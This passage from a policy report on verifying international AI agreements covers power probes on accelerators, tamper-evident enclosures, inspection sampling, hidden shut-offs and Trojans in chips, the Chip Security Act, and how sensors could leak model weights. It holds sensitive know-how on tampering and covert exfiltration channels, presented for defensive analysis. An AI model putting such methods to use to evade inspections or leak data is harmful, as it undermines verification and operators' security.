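| Who supplies them | The accelerator's designer and factory | A supplier the verifier trusts |
| Accelerators already in use | Not possible | Possible |
| Access needed | Data connection, plus inspections | Visits to install, inspect and perhaps read the probe |
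| What needs protection | The read path from the die | The probe, its cable and its position |
| If engineers find a flaw | May require a new accelerator | Replace or repair the probe |

A separate probe can be much simpler than an accelerator, and its designers can make security their main aim. The operator will also want assurance that the verifier's device has no hidden functions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that both sides agree on one simple, open design, and that the verifier keep the devices in tamper-evident enclosures and regularly inspect a random sample. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the probe measures everything that supplies the accelerator.

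Inspectors could read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors do, to limit what leaves the site. However, this slows detection. Kimpson's monitor detected hidden training after a median of three seconds, but that speed is of little use if an inspector reads the log once a month.

The number of accelerators is another obstacle. Keeping measurement errors small may require a probe on every accelerator, and Nvidia was expected to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024. Measuring each accelerator's power precisely may also require changing the server's design. A site with 100,000 accelerators would need only about 1,400 meters if each meter covered a rack of 72. But each reading would then include the power used by processors, network equipment and perhaps fans, and the verifier would have to estimate their share.

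### Four kinds of protection against tampering

O’Gara and colleagues distinguish four terms that people often use loosely:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | No relevant attacker has the means to interfere successfully |
| Tamper-resistant | Interference costs more than some relevant attackers can afford, but not all |
| Tamper-evident | Interference is possible, but an inspector can quickly and cheaply see that it took place |
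| Tamper-respondent | The device reacts when it detects interference, for example by deleting its keys |

Whether a box is tamper-proof or only tamper-resistant depends on the attacker. A box that is tamper-proof against a small company may only be tamper-resistant against a government.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that tamper evidence is enough for verification. A broken seal would expose an operator who is trying to cheat secretly, and the verifier already knows about one who breaks the rules openly. Enforcement is harder because the hardware may have to stop an operator who no longer cares about discovery. It must then disable the accelerator before anyone can disable the enforcement mechanism.

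### Enclosures, meshes and radio waves

The simplest published options are tamper-evident seals and cameras that record day and night. Nuclear inspectors have long used both, and most data centres already have cameras.

A mesh gives faster warning. It is a long, winding conductor embedded in the wall of an enclosure. A circuit continuously measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or moves it. The circuit needs power at all times, including during shipping, so the enclosure needs a battery or another backup supply.

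A physical unclonable function removes the need for a battery. Manufacturing variations give each enclosure's wall slightly different electrical properties, and the device calculates a secret key from them. Damage to the wall changes these properties, so the device can no longer produce the key or sign readings with it, and the verifier would notice the missing signatures. However, calculating the key may take seconds, and some intrusions require a response within milliseconds, so designers may also need active sensing whenever the device is on.

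Radio monitoring checks the whole space inside an enclosure. A transmitter fills it with radio waves, and a receiver measures how they reflect and spread. Opening the enclosure or putting an object inside should change the pattern. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, tests of a prototype had covered only one kind of intruding object.

Some strong enclosures are already on sale. In 2025 four devices held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic modules, and nobody had publicly broken them. But these devices protect cryptographic hardware, which gives off much less heat than an AI accelerator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also says that a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is unknown.

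### Heat, repairs and false alarms

An Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts, and all of that heat has to leave the enclosure. If the protective layer lies between the chip and its cooler, the temperature difference across it is

ΔT = P × d / (k × A)

where P is the heat in watts, d is the layer's thickness in metres, k is its thermal conductivity in watts per metre and degree, and A is its area in square metres. Suppose the heat passes through 1,600 square millimetres of ordinary plastic, with a conductivity of about 0.2. A film only a tenth of a millimetre thick would then need a difference of 375 degrees. A material that conducts 25 times better would still add 15 degrees.

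The enclosure could instead surround both the chip and the cooler, but then air or liquid has to pass through the wall. One proposal lets air in through a metal-coated foam that blocks any direct line of sight. Another keeps the cooling liquid in a closed loop and transfers its heat to a second loop at the wall. A verifier's probe is easier to cool inside an enclosure because its electronics need little power, but its connection to the accelerator's supply cable also needs protection.

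Heat can also cause false alarms. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4 percent per degree, so if a busy GPU warms a copper mesh by 40 degrees, the mesh's resistance rises by about 16 percent. The detector would have to distinguish this from the change caused by a small intrusion. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists rare false positives among 25 design goals, but gives no measured false-positive rate for any enclosure around an AI accelerator.

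The consequences of a false alarm depend on the response. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 accelerators each have an enclosure that raises one false alarm every 100 years on average. That makes 1,000 false alarms a year. If each leads to an inspection, the verifier must carry out about three inspections a day. If each permanently disables an accelerator worth 30,000 dollars, the operator loses 30 million dollars a year.

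Repairs are a more frequent reason to open an enclosure. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones. If hardware caused about three quarters of all interruptions, a rack of 72 accelerators would have roughly one such fault a month. Not every fault would require opening the rack, and designers could include spare accelerators to keep it closed for longer. Small enclosures would need opening less often, but designers would have to fit them more closely to each type of accelerator.

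*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years and produce a usable design in one to three years.

### The case for a safeguards standard

Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, and sorts possible adversaries into three tiers. Companies that want to avoid costs or reporting would mostly exploit weak software and firmware. Well-resourced groups outside government could also attempt some physical interference. States, with their specialised laboratories, could probably defeat an individual chip's protection. Ansari wants cheating to cost the first two tiers more than compliance, and tampering by states to leave evidence that inspectors can find later.

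This is close to how the IAEA works. Its inspectors cannot physically stop a country from misusing a nuclear plant, but they compare records of nuclear material, visit sites, use remote surveillance and take environmental samples so that a country that cheats runs a high risk of discovery.

Ansari's main argument is that altering thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive even for a state, so changes made at the design stage or in the factory are a greater worry. Tampering with many devices also takes many people, any of whom might reveal it. Dozens of employees took part in the technical changes that let Volkswagen cars wrongly pass emissions tests, and the secret did come out, but only after several years.

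Inspections can exploit the same need for scale, even with imperfect seals. If an operator has tampered with a share q of the devices, and an inspector recognises tampering on a given device with probability d, the chance of finding at least one case among k randomly chosen devices is

1 − (1 − q × d)^k

Suppose the operator has tampered with 1 percent of the devices and inspectors recognise only half of the tampered devices they examine. Checking about 600 devices would still give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors can check far more devices than a laboratory can take apart, because looking at a seal does not destroy anything.

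The calculation assumes that inspectors miss cases at random. If an operator found a way to defeat one type of seal without leaving a trace, it could probably do so every time. The probability d would then fall to almost zero, and a larger sample would not help. Some Cold War seals apparently turned out to be breakable. Using several kinds of protection reduces the risk.

Ordinary wear also makes tampering harder to detect. If repairs and accidents left 1 percent of the seals looking damaged, inspectors would find about six suspicious seals among 600 at an honest site and about nine at the dishonest site in the example, a difference that could easily be chance. They would need repair records, camera recordings or supervised maintenance to tell the two sites apart.

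### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

Ansari acknowledges several differences. Nuclear material is radioactive, so instruments can detect it at a border, while AI chips give no such signal. Inspectors could check every seal at a declared site and still know nothing about accelerators elsewhere. The IAEA also depends on the consent of member states, and its system took decades to build. Physical inspections need a lot of staff and do not provide continuous monitoring.

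The evidence for the proposed standard is also limited. Ansari made the assessments alone, from published work and without a formal survey of experts. Classified research may be further ahead. Ansari notes that nobody had built the leading designs for on-chip metering or tested them against physical attack.

Timing may be the hardest problem. In the example at the start of this report, 10,000 H100s completed a large training run in 26 days. If inspectors came every three months, the operator could finish such a run and copy the model before anyone saw a broken seal. Ansari points out that model weights, unlike nuclear material, are easy to copy once someone has access to them.

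More frequent signals could shorten the delay. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each accelerator regularly send a message that its enclosure is intact, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop sending it. This requires a permanent connection out of the data centre, which some operators will refuse for security reasons. Without that connection, inspectors would have to visit more often than every 26 days to find the broken seal before a run like the one in the example ended.

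## Checking the governance hardware for hidden functions and leaks

An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a device since inspectors closed it, but it doesn't show what was inside at the time. The verifier needs to know that the mechanism in the chip is the agreed one and not a version that under-reports. The operator needs to know that the mechanism contains no secret means of access to the operator's work and no shut-off that the operator hasn't accepted. In an agreement between rival states, one state or a company under its laws may have designed the chip, and the other may refuse to take the maker's word for what is in it.

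### Three disputes over hidden functions

In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let government agencies decrypt them with keys held in escrow. The algorithm was secret, so buyers could not examine it. The agencies could not fully rely on the chip either, because a checksum of only 16 bits protected the field in each message that identified the right key. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could find, in about 65,000 attempts, a false field that passed the check and left the agencies unable to read the message. The government eventually gave up the programme amid fierce opposition.

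Both sides in today's debate cite the case. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* presents it as proof that built-in government access creates weaknesses others can exploit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues for location checks on exported chips and replies that these checks need no new hardware and cannot read anyone's data.

Nvidia wrote its post after a dispute with China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, an accelerator designed for the Chinese market. The notice, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives in English, cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts who had reportedly called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It described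 no suspicious circuit or test result. Nvidia answered the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to various firms discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

Nvidia's denial may well be true, but a buyer would find it very hard to confirm. The episode is also a warning for anyone who wants to build verification into accelerators, because American proposals for such a feature were enough to cast suspicion on a chip that Nvidia says did not have one.

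These proposals have since moved closer to becoming law. The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to adopt a way to detect smuggling. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Bill Huizenga's office (*UNANIMOUS*).

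Supporters and critics disagree about what the bill would allow. The Action Fund writes that it explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed that June, has weaker wording. Nothing in it may be construed to direct the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or a location check that needs hardware changes. The Act would therefore not oblige the Secretary to require these, but it does not plainly forbid the Secretary from doing so. The Action Fund also says location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem, whereas Huizenga's text would let the Secretary keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

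Fears that a location check might expand to other functions have some basis. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* discusses a draft that would also have had the Commerce Department study ways to verify a chip's workload, reduce its performance or shut it down. Huizenga's version keeps a yearly review of possible enhancements for several years. The review would have to consider whether each method could introduce new vulnerabilities and estimate the cost of defeating it at scale.

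The feasibility of the tracking requirements is also disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

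On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export measures to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The same day, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told Scott's committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expected Congress to pass three export measures by the end of the year. As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

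The Act concerns a chip's location. A sensor that recognises workloads would collect far more sensitive information, so an operator would have more reason to demand proof of what else the hardware can do.

### What a clean test is worth

Trojan detection is the obvious place to look for such proof. But a side-channel test that finds nothing is only as informative as its chance of finding the particular circuit that worries the operator. If p is the operator's estimate, before the test, of the probability that the accelerator contains a hidden shut-off, the estimate after a clean result should be

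p′ = p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × (1 − a))

where d is the detection rate for that kind of circuit and a is the false-alarm rate. Suppose p is 20 percent and a is 5 percent:

| Detection rate for this kind of circuit | Probability of a hidden shut-off after a clean test |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the detector flags altered and unaltered chips equally often, so a clean result is no evidence that a chip is unaltered. A small shut-off circuit that stays inactive until it receives a secret message could come close to this case. Testing a thousand accelerators of the same design would hardly help, because the circuit would be in all of them and equally hard to detect in each.

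The golden chip used as the reference is another weak point. If the maker put the shut-off into the original design, the golden chip contains it too, and the two recordings match. Both states would therefore have to trust the source of the golden chip, and if they had a source they both trusted, they could buy the accelerators from it.

Some governance mechanisms, such as offline licensing, include an agreed shut-off, so an inspector who finds a circuit that can halt the accelerator must still establish who can trigger it. That depends on which public key the chip uses to check licences. An accelerator that accepts licences from someone other than the agreed body could have the same circuits and draw the same currents as one that doesn't, differing only in the few hundred bits that store the key.

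A hidden function may not need an extra circuit. Nvidia GPUs reportedly contain dozens of small control processors, and whoever writes their firmware could add a hidden function to it. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Part II* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees that a device with Secure Boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This protects an operator against outsiders who try to replace the firmware, but not against the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne add that auditors may find it hard to confirm what firmware does on a proprietary chip.

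More modestly, side-channel tests might help a verifier find chips in which somebody has removed or disabled a governance circuit. A circuit that runs all the time, such as a meter, should leave a steady trace, and a chip without that trace might look different from the rest of the batch. Nobody appears to have tried this on an accelerator.

### How much silicon a microscope can cover

Images give firmer evidence because a hidden circuit takes up silicon even while it is dormant, but a large chip has a great many cells to check. At the rates per cell that Puschner and colleagues recorded for their 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about 14 years to image an accelerator with, say, 5 billion cells, and engineers would have to check 1.2 million false alarms. A hundred microscopes could take the images in seven weeks.

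One of the security blocks that Petrie proposed for AI accelerators would be far easier to inspect because it would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, or at most about 10,000 cells. At the same rates, imaging would take 15 minutes and the comparison would produce two or three false alarms. Both estimates are optimistic, since leading accelerators have much smaller transistors than a 28-nanometre chip.

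A state could therefore confirm with reasonable effort that a small governance block matches its design. This would largely satisfy the verifier, but it would reassure the operator less, because the operator also has to worry about everything outside the block.

### A sampling example

Suppose somebody has altered 1 percent of a large batch, and destructive imaging of a sample always reveals an alteration. The chance that k randomly chosen chips are all sound is 0.99^k:

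| Chips inspected | Chance that all are sound | Chance of finding at least one altered chip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 200 | 13% | 87% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% |

Destroying 300 accelerators at 30,000 dollars each would cost 9 million dollars, not counting the laboratory's work. Puschner and colleagues' program recognised 70 percent of the altered cells at 28 nanometres. If inspectors recognised only that share of altered chips, they would need to destroy about 430 accelerators for the same chance of detection.

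If inspectors destructively examine 300 randomly chosen chips and find none altered, the two sides can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the chips are altered. A batch of 100,000 could still contain several hundred altered chips. If an attacker altered only ten, inspectors would have to destroy about 26,000 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

How many altered chips are tolerable depends on what the alteration does. If 1,000 accelerators in a group of 100,000 under-report their work, they could perform the training run in the earlier example, which took 10,000 H100s 26 days, in about 260 days. A verifier might accept that risk if other checks would probably catch such a long run. An operator who fears a hidden shut-off may tolerate fewer altered chips. A training run on 16,000 accelerators would include about 160 of them, and if they all stopped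 at once, the run would probably stop too. For an operator who fears theft, even one accelerator that leaks an encryption key could be unacceptable.

Sampling also works only if the maker cannot predict which chips will go to the laboratory. Inspectors should therefore draw them from the accelerators the operator has received, not from a set the factory has picked.

If every chip has been altered, examining one is enough, and the difficulty is in recognising the hidden function. If the maker included that function in the design files, comparing images of the chip with those files will not reveal it, so someone has to read the design itself.

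### Open and disclosed designs

Petrie and Aarne's design goals for the governance hardware include having no backdoors for surveillance or control, no deliberate security flaws, and a way for third parties to check that the system works as expected. They propose an open-source Guarantee Processor, which would monitor the accelerator and check its use against the agreed rules. If this processor is on the accelerator's die, it could have a dedicated block that outsiders can audit while the rest of the chip remains secret.

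Where to put the governance functions on the chip is a compromise between the verifier's interests and the operator's. Petrie and Aarne note that spreading them throughout the accelerator might make them harder to disable, which suits the verifier, but would also make them much harder to audit, which the operator will dislike. A separate block is easier to examine but perhaps also easier to cut off.

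Even within the block, publishing the design does not rule out hidden functions. Reviewers often overlook ordinary mistakes, and a deliberate flaw can look like one. The published files also describe what the designers intended, so someone still has to compare them with the manufactured chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an open research problem how to determine whether a scan of a chip's layout matches the code that describes its logic. Puschner and colleagues had an easier task because they started from the layout files. Design software can turn the same code into many different layouts, so inspectors would also need either the layout files or a way to reconstruct the logic from the scan.

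Disclosing the design of the whole accelerator would address the operator's worries about the rest of the silicon, but the designer would almost certainly refuse. The layout of a leading accelerator is among its owner's most valuable secrets, and a government that restricts exports of the chip will not want a rival to have the layout. Inspectors could instead compare the chip with its layout in a facility that both states guard, and release only the result. They would then have to trust the facility's computers, though these could be older and simpler machines.

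### Simple separate chips

Putting the verification functions on a simple, separate chip that both sides have vetted avoids part of this dispute, because its makers would have few commercial secrets to protect.

A verification chip could also use an older manufacturing process, which would make inspection more reliable. Puschner and colleagues found all the altered cells on their 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips, and Wang and colleagues' sensor array was on a 65-nanometre chip. An older process would make the chip slower, but this may be acceptable because it does not need to be as fast as an accelerator.

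Separate devices could also arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne estimate that governance hardware built into accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work to displace older accelerators from frontier development. They suggest replacing an existing part, such as the network card, with a version that contains the Guarantee Processor.

An attacker may find a governance device added beside the accelerator easier to separate from it than one built in, and the added device's supply chain also needs protection. More importantly, trust in the device does not extend to the accelerator. If China's regulators suspected a remote shut-off in the H20, an openly designed power meter on its supply cable would not have reassured them. Such a meter could, however, remove the need for governance functions inside the accelerator, and with it one reason for suspicion.

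### Trusted layers and later updates

Wang and colleagues suggest that a second, trusted factory could make the sensor array's two metal layers. The main factory, which makes the rest of the chip, could then not alter the wires that form the coils. However, it would still make the silicon below, which contains the switches that connect those wires into coils. If it altered the switches, they could connect the wrong wires even if the metal layers were made perfectly. Trusted metal layers would also not prevent a Trojan elsewhere in the accelerator.

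The proposal makes most sense when one company wants protection from a factory it doesn't fully trust. Two rival states would need a factory that both of them trust, or would have to watch each other's production. The top layers of an accelerator carry hundreds of amperes, so many chips would fail unless the second factory met the first one's standards exactly.

Even a perfect inspection covers the hardware and firmware only as they are on that day, and the maker could install a hidden function afterwards through an update. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the device to accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends a similar rule for mechanisms that can also enforce an agreement, so that no single party can switch off another's accelerators. However, any party with a veto can delay an urgent security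 repair, and a state might suspect its rival of doing so to exploit the flaw.

### What the sensor itself could reveal

A sensor with no hidden functions can still harm the operator, because it measures more than the verifier needs. Researchers have inferred the structure of neural networks from magnetic signals outside a GPU, and recovered weights of a small network with a probe directly over the die. Coils inside the die would be at least as close to the circuits as that probe was.

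Wang and colleagues address this by sending out only processed data, never the raw recordings. That is reasonable for a Trojan detector that reports to the owner's security firm. But a governance sensor would report to an outside party, perhaps a rival state, that otherwise has no access to the building, so it would create a new risk that the processing has to remove.

The less data leaves the chip, the better processing can limit leaks. Suppose the sensor reports one of three labels every second: training, inference or other work. Each label carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. A model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10¹² bits. Even if a malicious program used every label to encode part of the model, sending the whole model from a single chip would take about 32,000 years.

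This limit offers less protection in a large data centre, where 100,000 accelerators could send the whole model in about 117 days if each sent a different part. Even one chip could leak a short secret, since a 128-bit encryption key would fit into 81 seconds of labels. If each accelerator instead reported only once a day whether its work had matched the declaration, the whole data centre would need more than 40,000 years to send the model. But the verifier would then learn of a violation up to a day late, and an encryption key could still leak almost at once if 128 chips each sent one bit.

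These figures are upper limits for a sensor that somebody has deliberately turned into a transmitter. A sensor that works as intended would reveal much less about the model. Its labels would still show when a company trains, for how long and on how many accelerators, which competitors would like to know.

Operators already share some information of this kind with their suppliers. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use its monitoring software. According to Faisal, the software can track processors for US government audits. In its 2025 post, Nvidia had defended monitoring software by saying that it works with the user's knowledge and consent, but a cloud company that is required to run the tool has less choice about consenting.

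Sending only labels also means the verifier has to trust the firmware that produced them. One compromise is to store the raw recordings on site and analyse selected ones in a small computing cluster that both sides have secured. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes this arrangement for confidential checks more generally. The operator would have to accept that recordings containing traces of its models would be kept for some time, and both sides would have to guard them.

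### When security calls for a weaker signal

Companies and governments that want to protect AI models from theft have good reason to suppress the electromagnetic emissions that a verifier wants to measure. Intelligence agencies have for decades used shielding to protect rooms and equipment from electromagnetic eavesdropping, under American standards known as TEMPEST. The case for similar protection in AI data centres grows as models become more valuable.

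Shielding a room need not interfere with verification. A metal wall weakens the signal for an antenna outside, while a coil on the die or around a supply cable is on the inner side of the wall and still receives all of it. How well the wall protects the operator depends on frequency. In a thick sheet of metal, a field falls to about 37 percent of its strength over each distance

δ = √(ρ / (π × f × μ₀))

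where ρ is the metal's electrical resistivity, f is the frequency and μ₀ is the same constant as in the formula for the field of a wire. In copper, δ is about 9 micrometres at 48 megahertz, the frequency of one of the Trojan lines on the encryption chip, and about 0.46 millimetres at 20 kilohertz. A copper sheet 1 millimetre thick would absorb practically all of the first signal but let roughly a tenth of the second through. The pattern of AI work in a GPU's supply current lies mostly below 20 kilohertz, so it is among the harder signals to shield, although a magnetic field that slow also fades quickly with distance.

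Preventing leaks conflicts with verification if engineers weaken the signal at its source, by designing the hardware or software so that the chip's current depends less on the work it is doing. Some encryption chips are already designed this way to protect their keys from theft. On an accelerator, this protection would hide the work from both a thief and the verifier's sensor. An operator could install it for honest security reasons, but the verifier could not tell from the signal whether those were the only reasons.

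The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance which protective measures the operator may use, and record the reference signals with those measures in place. This works as long as declared and undeclared work still produce different signals. If they do not, the verifier has to rely on evidence other than emissions, such as network records and re-running the declared work. If the agreement instead bans such measures, the operator's models will be easier to steal, possibly by the state that asked for the sensor.
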